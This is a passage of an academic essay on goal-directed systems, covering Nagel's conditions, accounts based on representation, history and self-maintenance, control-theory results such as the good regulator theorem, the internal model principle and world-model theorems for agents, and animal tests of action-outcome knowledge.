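The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to describe goal-directed systems without mentioning goals, beliefs or desires. He needed such a description partly because he explained biological functions by goals. Shivering, for example, has the function of warming the body because it contributes to the goal of staying at about 37 degrees. Nagel developed the account in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and revised it in lectures that he published in the late 1970s. It has three conditions:

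- *Plasticity*: the system reaches the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths.
- *Persistence*: if something disturbs the system within a certain range, the system changes in a way that compensates and keeps it on course for the outcome.
- *Independent variables*: the quantities that compensate for one another are not tied together by physical law, so that any value of one could occur with any value of the others.

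A ball in a bowl settles at the bottom from any starting point and rolls back after a push, so it appears to have both plasticity and persistence. So does a pendulum with a little friction. Nagel needed the condition about independent variables to exclude them.

For a pendulum, the disturbed quantity is its angle from the vertical, and the compensating quantity is the force that pulls it back. If g is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is the angle, the acceleration back towards the lowest point is

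a = g sin θ.

When the pendulum is at 10 degrees, the pull accelerates it by about 1.7 metres per second squared, and at 20 degrees by about 3.4. Nobody can give a pendulum at 20 degrees the pull it has at 10 degrees, at least without changing gravity, so the pendulum fails the condition. The ball also fails it, because the slope under the ball fixes the force on it.

A thermostat passes Nagel's test because the heater can be either on or off when the room is cold. Whether it comes on depends on a wire that someone could cut. Nagel's own example was the body's control of its water content. When the blood contains too much water, the kidneys may excrete a lot or a little, and in a person with kidney disease they may well excrete the wrong amount.

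Whether a system meets Nagel's independence condition depends on which variables one chooses. A pendulum's angle and speed both affect how it moves, and they are independent, because one can release it at 20 degrees either from rest or with a push. Nagel's defenders should therefore specify that the compensating quantity must be independent of the disturbed one. The condition would then draw much the same distinction as error sensing does, because it would require a separate mechanism that could go wrong.

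Nagel's conditions thus separate the thermostat from the ball, but they do not help with the man looking for matches, who never finds any, or with the cat, which may show plasticity and persistence towards both mice and cream. Philosophers have proposed three main additions to the conditions to deal with such cases.

### An internal representation of the goal

Woodfield himself thought that the central case of having a goal is wanting something. On this view, a goal is the content of a desire, and machines and simple organisms have goals only to the extent that they have internal states that work like desires. In *Purposive Explanation in Psychology* (1972), Margaret Boden also tied purpose to an inner representation of the goal. She argued that a machine could have such representations, so explaining behaviour by purposes need not conflict with a mechanistic account of the mind.

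This addition deals with both of Scheffler's problems. The man represents matches whether or not there are any, and the cat is hunting a mouse if it represents catching a mouse as the thing to be done. Tugby objects that simple goal-directed systems do not seem to have literal inner representations. If a thermostat's setting counts as a representation, the condition adds little to ordinary feedback, and it is still unclear whether the setting represents the temperature of the room or of the thermometer. If the setting does not count, the thermostat has no goal by this condition. Many people would accept that, but the same reasoning could also exclude bacteria.

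Hill and colleagues object for a different reason. They distinguish *being goal-directed*, a feature of what a system does, from *having a goal*, one possible explanation of that behaviour. Birds collect material for a nest and stop when it will protect their eggs. They may be following simple rules that respond to the state of the nest, or they may be using memory and learning. Biologists have to find out which by experiment, so a definition of goal-directed behaviour should not assume the answer. The biologist Ernst Mayr's requirement of a genetic programme has the same fault, since some birds inherit their song and others learn it. This is a good argument against making representation part of the definition of goal-directed behaviour, but it leaves open whether a system that *has* a goal must represent it.

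### A history of effects

Larry Wright looked to the past instead. In *Teleological Explanations* (1976), he proposed that a system does B for the sake of G if and only if

1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

The ball's rolling tends to bring it to the bottom of the bowl, but this is not why it rolls, since the same ball would roll off a table. A cat, by contrast, waits at mouseholes because waiting there has tended to produce mice, either for this cat or for its ancestors. The cat is therefore waiting for a mouse rather than for cream, which does not come out of mouseholes and played no part in how the behaviour arose. A missile can also have a goal by this standard, because engineers chose its steering mechanism for its tendency to hit targets.

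Wright's account does not require the system itself to perceive what its actions achieve. Natural selection or an engineer may have selected the behaviour for its effects, and a system that inherited the behaviour could continue it without registering any effects.

The problem of the missing goal is harder for Wright to solve. Looking in drawers tends to turn up matches, even if it fails on a particular night, but no procedure of the alchemists ever tended to produce the philosopher's stone. The second condition may also be too broad. In 1976, Christopher Boorse raised a case against Wright's similar account of functions. A man's obesity keeps him from exercising, and he remains obese because he does not exercise. The obesity persists because of its effect, but hardly anyone would say that its function is to prevent exercise.

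Tugby explains that Nagel took goal-directedness to depend on how a system is organised now, which seems to make its history irrelevant. If a storm in a scrapyard assembled an exact copy of a heat-seeking missile, the copy would chase aircraft just as the original does. On Wright's account, however, it would not do so for the sake of hitting them. Accepting this conclusion means that two systems that sense and adjust in exactly the same way may differ in whether they have a goal.

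### Self-maintenance

Hans Jonas, who criticised cybernetics in the 1950s and again in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), thought it confused serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo serves the purposes of the people who launch it, but it makes no difference to the torpedo whether it hits. An organism must keep taking in matter and energy to exist. Jonas argued that this need gives it a stake in what it does, which feedback alone cannot provide. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, draws on mid-twentieth-century critics of cybernetics to argue that every goal must belong to an agent. The purpose of an artefact such as a knife comes from its maker or user, so Nahas thinks it a mistake to explain the purposes of organisms by analogy with artefacts.

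Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (2025), give a more detailed account of this kind. They begin with the idea that a goal is an *attractor*, a state towards which a system tends to move, as a ball on a hilly surface tends to settle in a valley. If that were all, no system could ever make an error, because wherever it ended up would be its goal, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. They compare an agent not to the ball but to a system that also shapes the surface. It holds a valley in place for a while and then, after reaching it, forms another. They set three requirements for such behaviour:

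- *Initiation*: the goal shapes the behaviour from the start. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note while walking did not go for the walk in order to find it, but bending down to pick it up is directed at the note.
- *Modulatory execution*: the agent can compensate for small disturbances, such as wind, and can change its strategy when it meets an obstacle, such as a blocked road to the shop.
- *Termination*: success leads the agent on to something else. After a failure, it adjusts its attempt, tries another way or gives up the goal for a different one. A faulty washing machine that endlessly repeats its cycle does none of these.

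Goals form a network in which some serve as means to others. In Barandiaran and Rama's example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in a particular glass. She looks in the refrigerator and the pantry, tries a shop, finds the drink in a café, and then starts looking for the glass. Each failure affects what she does next because the failed step served a higher goal. The goal at the top of the network is to maintain the agent's whole organisation of habits and skills. Failure can threaten this organisation, and they think this is why it counts as failure for the agent and not just for an observer.

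Barandiaran and Rama's account allows goals that nobody can reach. A migrating bird may keep flying towards a breeding ground that climate change has ruined, because the old destination still organises its flight. They also apply the account to a well-known mistake that infants make between 8 and 12 months old. An experimenter hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it at place B while the infant watches, and after a few seconds the infant reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama hold that the infant is still trying to get the toy, but that its well-practised reach no longer fits this goal. If the goal were defined by where the hand ended up, the infant's goal would have been to reach A.

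The three requirements do not by themselves exclude machines. An engineer could build a robot that changes its strategy, stops when it succeeds and abandons hopeless tasks for better ones. Barandiaran and Rama would still deny that it had goals of its own unless it also had a fragile organisation to maintain. But then whether the robot has goals of its own depends on self-maintenance, not on how it pursues a particular goal. Rosenblueth and Wiener could again ask what difference self-maintenance makes to the analysis of the robot's behaviour.

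We also cannot tell from self-maintenance which goal the cat has, because mice and cream would both feed it. Some goal-directed behaviour does not preserve the individual at all. A honeybee that stings a mammal, for example, usually dies. If we say that the sting serves the colony, the system whose survival matters is no longer the bee that stings.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, try to make the idea of self-maintenance more exact. They argue that persistence and return to a preferred state are not sufficient for agency, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. They separate four properties that other writers often conflate. A system has *autonomy* if it regenerates, from within, the structures that constrain its own processes, as a cell does when it makes its own enzymes but a candle flame does not, since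 it doesn't make its wick. A system has *goal-directedness* if its maintenance is biased towards keeping it viable. It has *agency* if it also adjusts its dealings with the environment in anticipation of possible futures, and *open-endedness* if it can remake the variables and norms that define its viability. On these definitions, goal-directedness does not require anticipation, let alone knowledge of what each action does. They are mainly concerned with organisms, though, and someone who thinks that a thermostat has a goal could reply that they have defined a different property.

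### Direction from outside

Representation, history and self-maintenance are conditions on the system or its past, whereas the biologist Daniel McShea argues that direction comes from outside. In *Upper-Directed Systems* (2012), he proposed that a goal-directed entity sits inside a larger field that guides it. A bacterium swimming towards food is inside a chemical gradient, and a torpedo that homes in on sound is inside the sound field of its target. If either goes off course, the field is still there to direct it back, which explains the entity's persistence and plasticity. On this view, the entity needs some mechanism for responding to the field, but it does not need to perceive how its actions bear on a goal.

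A field theory has to explain how the man can look for matches that do not exist, since no field surrounds them. McShea answers in *Machine Wanting* (2013) that wants are themselves large-scale structures that direct the thoughts and actions within them. "Outside" then means outside the part being directed, so the field may be inside the person. This makes his view closer to Woodfield's and Boden's than it first appears, although such a want does not have to be a representation.

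If the food is spread evenly, the bacterium has no gradient to follow and wanders, even though its receptors work perfectly. It wanders in the same way if the gradient is present but its receptors are disabled. McShea is right that the receptors do not supply the direction by themselves, but the bacterium also has to respond to the gradient, and that response is a simple form of sensing. A marble in a bowl needs no sensing. Gravity acts on it throughout the bowl and brings it back whenever it strays, so a theory that relies on the field alone must either attribute a goal to the marble or explain what the marble lacks.

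## Whether a successful controller must contain a model

A bacterium that follows a chemical gradient senses something about its surroundings, but it may know nothing about what its swimming does. Some theorists think successful control is enough to show that a system has such knowledge. If every reliable controller must contain a model of what it controls, we can infer the model from the reliability without looking inside the controller. The thermostat, the bacterium and the cat would then all have something like action-outcome knowledge. Several theorems seem to support this inference, but they use "model" in very different senses.

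### The good regulator theorem

The best known of them is by the engineer Roger Conant and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), they aimed to show that anyone who designs a regulator must make a model, and that a brain that regulates well must form models of its environment.

Their theorem involves three quantities. S is the state of the system, R is what the regulator does, and Z is the outcome that S and R jointly produce. For example, the day may be cold, mild or hot (S), an air-conditioning unit heats, rests or cools (R), and the room ends up at some temperature (Z). Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if the outcome varies as little as possible. They measure the variation by the entropy

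H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

which is zero if the same outcome always occurs. The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator gives one fixed response to each state of the system, so that R = h(S) for some mapping h. This mapping is all that they mean by a model.

The proof relies on the fact that shifting probability towards the more common of two outcomes lowers the entropy. Suppose that half of all days are mild, and that on these days the unit picks at random between an action that leaves the room at 20 degrees and one that leaves it at 21. On all other days the room ends up at 20. The room is then at 20 degrees on three-quarters of days and at 21 on the rest, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. If the unit always chose the action that leads to 20, the entropy would be zero. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes from the same state. It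 may still mix actions that lead to the same outcome, but this serves no purpose, and a simpler regulator would use only one of them. Choosing one action for each state gives the mapping h.

The mapping can be trivial. If the temperature of a perfectly insulated room depends only on the unit, a unit that always does the same thing is optimal, and h maps every state to that one action. Entropy measures only how much the outcomes vary, so a unit that always held the room at 35 degrees would be as optimal as one that held it at 20. Conant and Ashby grant that some optimal regulators are not models, although they regard these as needlessly complex.

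The theorem is even less informative about ordinary thermostats. Conant and Ashby consider regulation by error primitive, because the error must occur before the regulator can respond. They contrast it with a cow in a stream of icy air, whose brain temperature rises without falling first because its skin senses the cold before its blood has cooled. They say that much of their argument also holds for regulation by error, but a thermostat that lets the room swing between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees is not optimal.

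Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the proof assumes the regulator observes the system's state directly. A device that merely copied its input to its output would then count as a model. Giving the regulator only indirect data about the state fixes this problem, but the theorem still shows only that an optimal regulator behaves *as if* it first worked out the state and then acted on it.

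Wentworth therefore looked for conditions under which a regulator really must store a model. Imagine a controller that reads its sensors in the morning, stores something, and learns only in the evening what it has to do. He requires that

- the controller acts optimally,
- it must keep information from the morning until the evening,
- it stores as little as it can, and
- the possible evening tasks are varied enough.

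"Varied enough" means that whenever two morning readings give different probabilities for the state of the building, at least one task calls for different actions after them. The controller then has to store something different for each of those readings. If two readings give the same probabilities, no task requires it to tell them apart, and storing the difference would waste memory. Its memory therefore corresponds exactly to the probabilities of the building's possible states, given the morning reading.

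This is a model in a much fuller sense, but a thermostat has only one task and does not need to store readings. The stored probabilities also describe the state of the building, not the heater's effect on it, so a planner would need them in addition to action-outcome knowledge.

### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a narrower theorem, which Francis and Wonham set out in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (1976). A small example shows the idea. A room loses 1 degree per step to the outside, and a controller heats it by half the error. The error after each step is

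e′ = e − 0.5e + 1 = 0.5e + 1.

The error settles at 2 degrees, because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. The room stays permanently 2 degrees too cold, since only an error of 2 degrees makes the controller add the 1 degree of heating the room needs.

The controller can also keep a running sum s of all past errors and add a tenth of it to the heating, which becomes 0.5e + 0.1s. Engineers call this *integral control*. Starting from the shortfall of 2 degrees with s at zero, the errors are 2, 2, 1.8, 1.5, 1.17 and so on. After a slight overshoot, the error disappears and the sum settles at 10, a tenth of which exactly matches the heat loss of 1 degree per step. If the weather turns colder and the room loses 1.5 degrees per step, errors reappear until the sum settles at 15.

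The designer could instead have added a constant 1 degree of heating, but that removes the shortfall only if the loss is exactly 1 degree. At a loss of 1.2, the room would again be 0.4 degrees too cold. Francis and Wonham asked what a controller needs to remove the error completely, even when the system's properties change slightly. For linear systems, they proved that the feedback loop must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. A constant heat loss comes from a process in which a quantity stays constant, and the sum of past errors copies that process because it also stays constant when there is no error.

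The controller needs a different copy for other kinds of disturbance. If the heat loss grows by 0.1 degrees at every step, the controller with the sum stays 1 degree behind, because the sum must rise by 1 each time to offset the growing loss. A second sum, which adds up the values of the first, would remove this lag. If the loss varies with the time of day, the controller needs a part that can oscillate by itself with a period of 24 hours.

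The principle requires the controller to contain a copy of the disturbance, but not of the effect of its own actions. If the heater loses half its power, the sum settles at 20 instead of 10. It would also settle at 20 if the heater worked properly and the room lost 2 degrees per step, so the controller cannot distinguish a weak heater from a cold day. If someone crosses the heater's wires, the growing sum drives the room further from its target. The principle therefore requires error sensing with a memory, but not effect sensing.

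The fact that the sum encodes the heat loss is also easy to overinterpret. In the plain controller, the lasting error of 2 degrees encodes the loss too, since the error is always twice the loss. But the sum keeps its value once the error is gone, so it can continue to control the heater.

### How a bacterium compares concentrations

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in runs of about a second, interrupted by short tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractant is rising, so its runs up a gradient last longer than its runs down. The cell detects the rise by comparing concentrations over time rather than between its two ends.

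The bacterium's receptors send a signal that makes it tumble. When attractant binds to them, they become less active and the cell keeps swimming. Over the following seconds or minutes, enzymes attach methyl groups to the receptors, which restores their activity. The level of methylation therefore lags behind the concentration and serves as a short memory of it. The recovery is nearly exact for some attractants, so the cell tumbles about as often in a uniformly rich solution as in a uniformly poor one.

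In *Robustness in Simple Biochemical Networks* (1997), Barkai and Leibler asked how a cell could manage this without exactly the right amount of each enzyme. In their model, the enzyme that removes methyl groups acts only on active receptors. In simplified form, if enzymes add the groups at rate r and remove them at rate bA, where A is the activity, the methylation m changes at the rate

dm/dt = r − bA = b(A* − A), where A* = r/b.

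The methylation level stops changing only when A equals A*, whatever the concentration. In *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Bacterial Chemotaxis through Integral Feedback Control* (2000), Yi, Huang and colleagues pointed out that this is integral control, since the methylation adds up past errors in the activity just as s adds up past errors in temperature. They also argued that a cell needs some form of integral control to adapt this robustly.

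The methylation comes to encode the background concentration, as the sum encodes the heat loss. The receptors' activity then reflects the difference between the present concentration and this background, which indicates whether conditions have improved over the last few seconds. This is the loose version of effect sensing. If researchers suddenly mix more attractant evenly into the liquid, the bacteria stop tumbling for a while, although their swimming did not cause the improvement. The cell also has no use for a record of where a tumble would take it, because the new direction is random.

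The integral control returns the receptors to A*, which is different from bringing the cell to food. A cell that adapted instantly would always keep its receptors at A* and would never climb a gradient. We attribute the goal of reaching food to the swimming, whereas the internal model principle applies to the chemistry that resets the sensor.

In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of the AI research podcast AXRP, Wentworth noted that biologists describe *E. coli* as keeping an internal model of the world and using it to make decisions, but the models they write down of the bacterium are simple dynamical ones. The two descriptions are compatible here, provided the "internal model" is understood to be a single number in the equations.

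### Controllers that seem to need no model

Critics of internal models point to devices and organisms that regulate well without any obvious model. Ashby himself built one such device, the *homeostat*, in the 1940s. It had four units, each with a pivoting magnet whose position affected the other units through electric currents. If a magnet swung beyond its limits, a stepping switch changed that unit's connections to another of 25 settings with randomly chosen values. The switch kept stepping until the magnets settled. When Ashby reversed one of the connections, the machine went through new settings until it was stable again.

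The homeostat can therefore recover from crossed wires without identifying the fault. It detects only that a setting has failed, which is again effect sensing in the loose version. It keeps no record of what the rejected settings did, so if the same fault recurred, it would have to search again.

The control theorist William Powers argued in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973) that organisms control what they perceive rather than what they do. A driver in a gusty crosswind turns the wheel to keep her view of the lane steady. Her steering matches the gusts, although she doesn't measure the wind or choose a steering angle in advance. Powers demonstrated this with two rubber bands knotted together. An experimenter pulls one end around while a volunteer moves the other to keep the knot over a dot. The volunteer's hand closely mirrors the experimenter's, although the volunteer needs to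 watch only the knot.

The same is true of the room. Once the plain controller has settled, it heats by exactly 1 degree, which matches the heat loss, and it stores nothing. This is a good argument against inferring that a regulator contains a model because its actions match the state of the system. But the driver's loop, like the thermostat's, works only if its connections have the right sign, and Powers's basic loop contains nothing that would detect a wrong sign.

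Tim van Gelder's example, in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), is the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. Two weighted arms hang from a spindle that the engine turns. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. Van Gelder argued that the angle of the arms does not represent the engine's speed, because angle and speed continuously determine each other. William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed, since the valve can respond to the speed only through the arms. Bechtel seems right, but this shows only that the governor senses error.

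The internal model principle concerns only controllers that remove the error completely. A simple governor leaves some error. Under a heavier load, the engine settles at a slightly lower speed, much as the room settles 2 degrees below its target. The governor is therefore also not a counterexample to the principle.

#### A controller that does not know which way its actions work

One might still think that a controller must at least contain the information that heating warms the room. In the early 1980s the engineer Stephen Morse conjectured that no controller of a certain general kind could stabilise a system without knowing the direction of its own effect in advance. The mathematician Roger Nussbaum refuted him in *Some Remarks on a Conjecture in Parameter Adaptive Control* (1983). In a version that later became standard, the error x changes according to

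dx/dt = ax + bu,

where u is the controller's output. The designer knows neither a nor b, and does not even know whether b is positive or negative. The controller follows the rule

u = k² cos(k) · x, with dk/dt = x².

The number k grows as long as there is any error. As it grows, k² cos(k) swings between positive and negative values of increasing size. While the sign is wrong, the error may grow, but a larger error makes k reach values with the right sign sooner.

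To see why the process ends, multiply the first equation by x and integrate. With x₀ and k₀ as the starting values, this gives

x²/2 = x₀²/2 + ∫ (a + b s² cos s) ds, taken from s = k₀ to s = k.

If k grew without limit, the integral would reach arbitrarily large negative values, whichever sign b has. But the left side is a square and cannot be negative. So k must stop growing, which it can do only if the error goes to zero.

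Like the reversing thermostat, this controller finds the right direction by trial. If the error would grow by itself (a is positive), an observer may be able to work out the direction afterwards, because the error can die away only if the final value of k² cos(k) has the opposite sign to b. The controller then contains one fact about what its actions do, although its designer gave it no place to store such a fact. An open window can mislead this controller too, because k keeps growing while the disturbance lasts and eventually reverses a working heater.

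### Models that an observer attributes

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accept that many systems perform tasks with no apparent model, but prove that every good regulator has one. These claims are compatible because the model is part of how an observer interprets the system.

Virgo and colleagues describe an agent by an internal state, which determines its action and changes with each sensor reading, and the environment by a state of its own. An observer decides which combinations of the two states are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of good combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they enter it. The observer can then interpret an agent in a given internal state as believing that the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state in this set. Virgo and colleagues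 prove that these beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would, except that the agent may forget things.

A thermostat controls a room whose temperature rises by 1 degree per step with the heater on and falls by 1 with it off. It switches the heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21, and leaves it unchanged at 20. The system then cycles through four combinations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. An observer can say that when the heater is on, the thermostat believes that the room is at 19 or 20. After another step of heating, the room must be at 20 or 21. If the thermometer then reads 21, the heater goes off, and the observer can say that the thermostat now believes that the room is at 20 or 21. This belief is true, but the reading would have justified the more exact belief that the room is at 21.

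The proof also covers a doorstop. It has only one internal state, so an observer must always attribute the same belief to it, roughly that the door is in a state in which it will stay open. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They also stress that the observer chooses where the agent ends, what it is trying to do and how it does it. Baltieri and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, similarly connect the models of the internal model principle to attributed beliefs.

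A doorstop does not even sense an error, so having a model in this sense meets none of the four readings of De Florio's first criterion. A more informative question would be how much the attributed beliefs depend on what the system has sensed. By that standard, the thermostat does only slightly better than the doorstop.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Each controller so far has had one goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what an agent must have learned if it can pursue many goals. Their environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. The probability that an action taken in one state leads to another does not change over time. The *world model* consists of estimates of these probabilities.

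The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals, and its *depth* n is the number of subgoals. A goal may also offer alternatives, such as a maintenance robot's goal of either repairing a machine through a series of steps or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. Richens and colleagues assume only that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They do not assume that the agent is rational or has any particular design.

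Their method is to offer the agent a choice of bets. Suppose we want to find the probability p that switching on the heater in a cold room makes it warm by the next step. We give the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- open the blinds now, then try the heater in the cold room ten times and succeed at most k times; or
- open the window now, then try the heater in the cold room ten times and succeed more than k times.

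The blinds and the window only show which alternative the agent is pursuing. If p is 0.7, the chance of more than six successes is 65 per cent, so for k = 6 the best agent opens the window. For k = 7 it opens the blinds, because the chance of at most seven successes is 62 per cent. The agent switches at the median number of successes, and the procedure estimates p as (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65. We need to see only the agent's first action for each k, not the ten attempts. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model.

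Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.17 if the agent can handle goals of depth 21, and about 0.05 at depth 201. Even with δ = 0.9, which allows the agent to succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, the bound at depth 201 is about 0.16. The bound is less informative for rare events, since an error of 0.01 matters much more when p is 0.001 than when p is 0.5.

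An agent is exempt from the requirement to contain a model if it pursues only goals that it must reach with its next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. It would choose the heater over the blinds whether their chances of warming the room were 90 and 10 per cent or 51 and 49. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices, even if they are optimal, put no limits on what these probabilities could be. The thermostat is exempt for this reason, and also because it has only one goal.

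They also tried a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With the queries' depth parameter set to 10, the average error was 0.171 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.066 for agents trained on 10,000. Raising the parameter to 600 reduced the better-trained agents' error to 0.031. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the procedure worked even though the theorem's assumptions did not hold. But these agents had been built to learn a model and plan with it, so the experiment shows only that the procedure can recover a model the agent already has. It gives no evidence that agents of a different design acquire one.

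#### Chance, hidden states and memory

Other theorems drop some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that choose partly at random and cannot fully see their environment, provided that δ is below one half. An agent that tossed a fair coin for its first action could be half as good as the best agent and reveal nothing. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also treats choices as bets, and requires the agent to do well only on average over a range of tasks. It shows that an agent that cannot see everything needs memory that works somewhat like beliefs.

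Cifuentes notes that his theorem holds even if all states look alike to the agent. After its first action, the agent can move at random and still do as well as possible on the goals in the proof, and it may reach a goal without registering it. It needs the probabilities only to decide which bet to take. If the goals concerned what the agent observes instead of the hidden states, it could act optimally without knowing the underlying world. Such an agent could thus have some action-outcome knowledge without error sensing.

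### Whether the system uses the model

The theorem of Richens and colleagues comes closest of these results to action-outcome knowledge, because the probabilities they extract describe what each action leads to. However, it covers only half of that reading, because the agent copes with new goals in an unchanged environment. The theorem doesn't show whether the agent could adjust if someone crossed the heater's wires. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent that adapts to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Neither result concerns self-attribution, since a table of probabilities need not represent whose actions it describes.

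Richens and colleagues state that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. An agent could consist only of an enormous table that lists an action for every goal and history. If the entries are good enough, the betting procedure will extract p from the table quite accurately, even though the table doesn't contain p and the agent never calculates with it. If the heater became weaker, someone would have to correct a vast number of entries one by one, whereas a controller with a list of effects would have to correct only one.

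A table like this would be impossibly large for any serious range of goals. A real agent has to store its policy more compactly, and it can do so efficiently by storing p once and calculating the rest. This makes it plausible that capable agents use something like the model we can extract from them, but the argument depends on the need to save storage and is not part of the proof. Wentworth had to assume a penalty on storage for the same reason. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes the explicit label that tells the agent which task it faces. The agent's memory must then contain what it has learned about its situation, and researchers can look for it there.

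Researchers have to intervene on a system to find out whether it uses a model. Suppose they change the part that seems to store the heater's effect. If every plan involving the heater changes to match and other plans stay the same, the system is using that part as a model. Researchers have run such tests on trained networks that seem to plan. Richens and colleagues warn that the method can be circular when used to prove that a model exists, because an agent that responds so consistently to interventions must already have a causal model. The circularity matters less if researchers already know that a model exists and only want to find out what it does.

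## Tests of whether animals know what their actions bring about

Psychologists change what a rat's action does, or how much the rat wants the result, and see whether the rat behaves differently. They use this indirect method because they cannot edit a stored list of effects in the rat.

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson used these two changes to decide when we may explain an animal's action by a belief and a desire. The action has to meet two conditions:

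- *Belief condition*: the animal performs the action because it believes that the action causes access to the outcome.
- *Desire condition*: the animal performs the action because it wants the outcome.

If an animal acts because it knows that the action causes an outcome and wants that outcome, it can adjust when either condition changes. It should act less once the action stops causing the outcome, and also once it no longer wants the outcome. Heyes and Dickinson (1995) explain in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* that evolution makes a lot of behaviour look rational in the situations an animal normally meets. We can therefore tell whether a belief lies behind the behaviour only when the behaviour no longer has its normal consequences.

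### Devaluing the outcome

The usual test of the desire condition is *outcome devaluation*. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) let hungry rats earn one food by pressing a lever and gave them a second food regardless of what they did. They then made one group averse to the earned food and a control group averse to the free food. Researchers usually create such an aversion by letting a rat eat the food and then injecting it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. When the rats could press the lever again, this time without receiving food, those averse to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

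If food had arrived during the test, a rat could have pressed, tasted the food and learned then that pressing now had a bad result. Without food, the rat had to combine two things it had learned at different times: that pressing produces this food, and that this food is now repulsive. The illness alone cannot explain the difference, because the control group had been ill too. Further tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

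A rat may have to learn that it no longer wants a food before it changes what it does to get it. Heyes and Dickinson describe experiments in which rats worked for food pellets or sucrose solution when hungry and then became thirsty. Their behaviour changed to suit their thirst only if they had already consumed both when thirsty. Rats that learned to press a lever for pellets when hungry also pressed less when full only if they had eaten the pellets when full before. A researcher who did not give the rats this experience could wrongly conclude that their pressing did not depend on what they wanted.

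### Giving the outcome for nothing

To test the belief condition, researchers can leave the outcome as attractive as before and make the action unnecessary. This is called *contingency degradation*. Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, trained 57 rats to press a lever for water. For each second of a session, he set one probability of water if the rat pressed and another if it did not. The difference between the two measures what pressing contributes:

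ΔP = P(water | press) − P(water | no press).

Suppose that the probability of water is 0.1 with a press and zero without one, so that ΔP, the difference between the two, is 0.1. If the experimenter raises the probability without a press to 0.1 as well, ΔP falls to zero. Water still follows a press as often as before, but pressing no longer gets the rat any extra water. Hammond's rats pressed less when water became as likely without a press, whereas a learner that merely strengthened whatever came before a reward would have kept pressing.

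However, free water might also quench a rat's thirst or keep it busy at the spout. In 1989 Dickinson and Mulatero controlled for this by training rats to earn two different rewards with two actions, then giving one of the rewards for free as well. The rats cut back mainly on the action that earned the free reward, although less thirst or more time at the spout should have reduced both actions.

With people, researchers can also ask what they think their actions do. In *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* (2019), participants could press a space bar to win 25 pence at a time. After each two-minute block, they judged how far pressing had caused the rewards. As the title says, the knowledge of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder did not match their behaviour. Someone can thus know what an action does without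 this knowledge controlling the action. A failed test shows only that knowledge did not guide the behaviour, and this may mean something different for a patient who can answer questions than for a rat that cannot.

### Food that moves away

A more drastic test reverses the effect of an action. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put hungry chicks in a narrow runway with a food cup from which they had learned to eat. Photocells followed the chick's shadow, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For the experimental chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did. If a chick at distance d walks a distance x towards the cup, its new distance is

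d − x + 2x = d + x.

If a chick at distance d from the food cup walked x away from it, the cup followed by 2x, and the distance shrank to d − x. The chick therefore had to walk away from the food to reach it. For control chicks, the cup moved only half as far as the chick did, so walking x towards it brought them x/2 closer. Each group had 20 chicks. For half of each group only the cup moved, and for the other half the walls around the chick moved with the cup.

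The chicks had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup on each trial.

| What moved | Successful trials, cup moving twice as far | Successful trials, cup moving half as far |
|---|---|---|
| Cup alone | 35% | 99% |
| Cup and surroundings | 22% | 94% |

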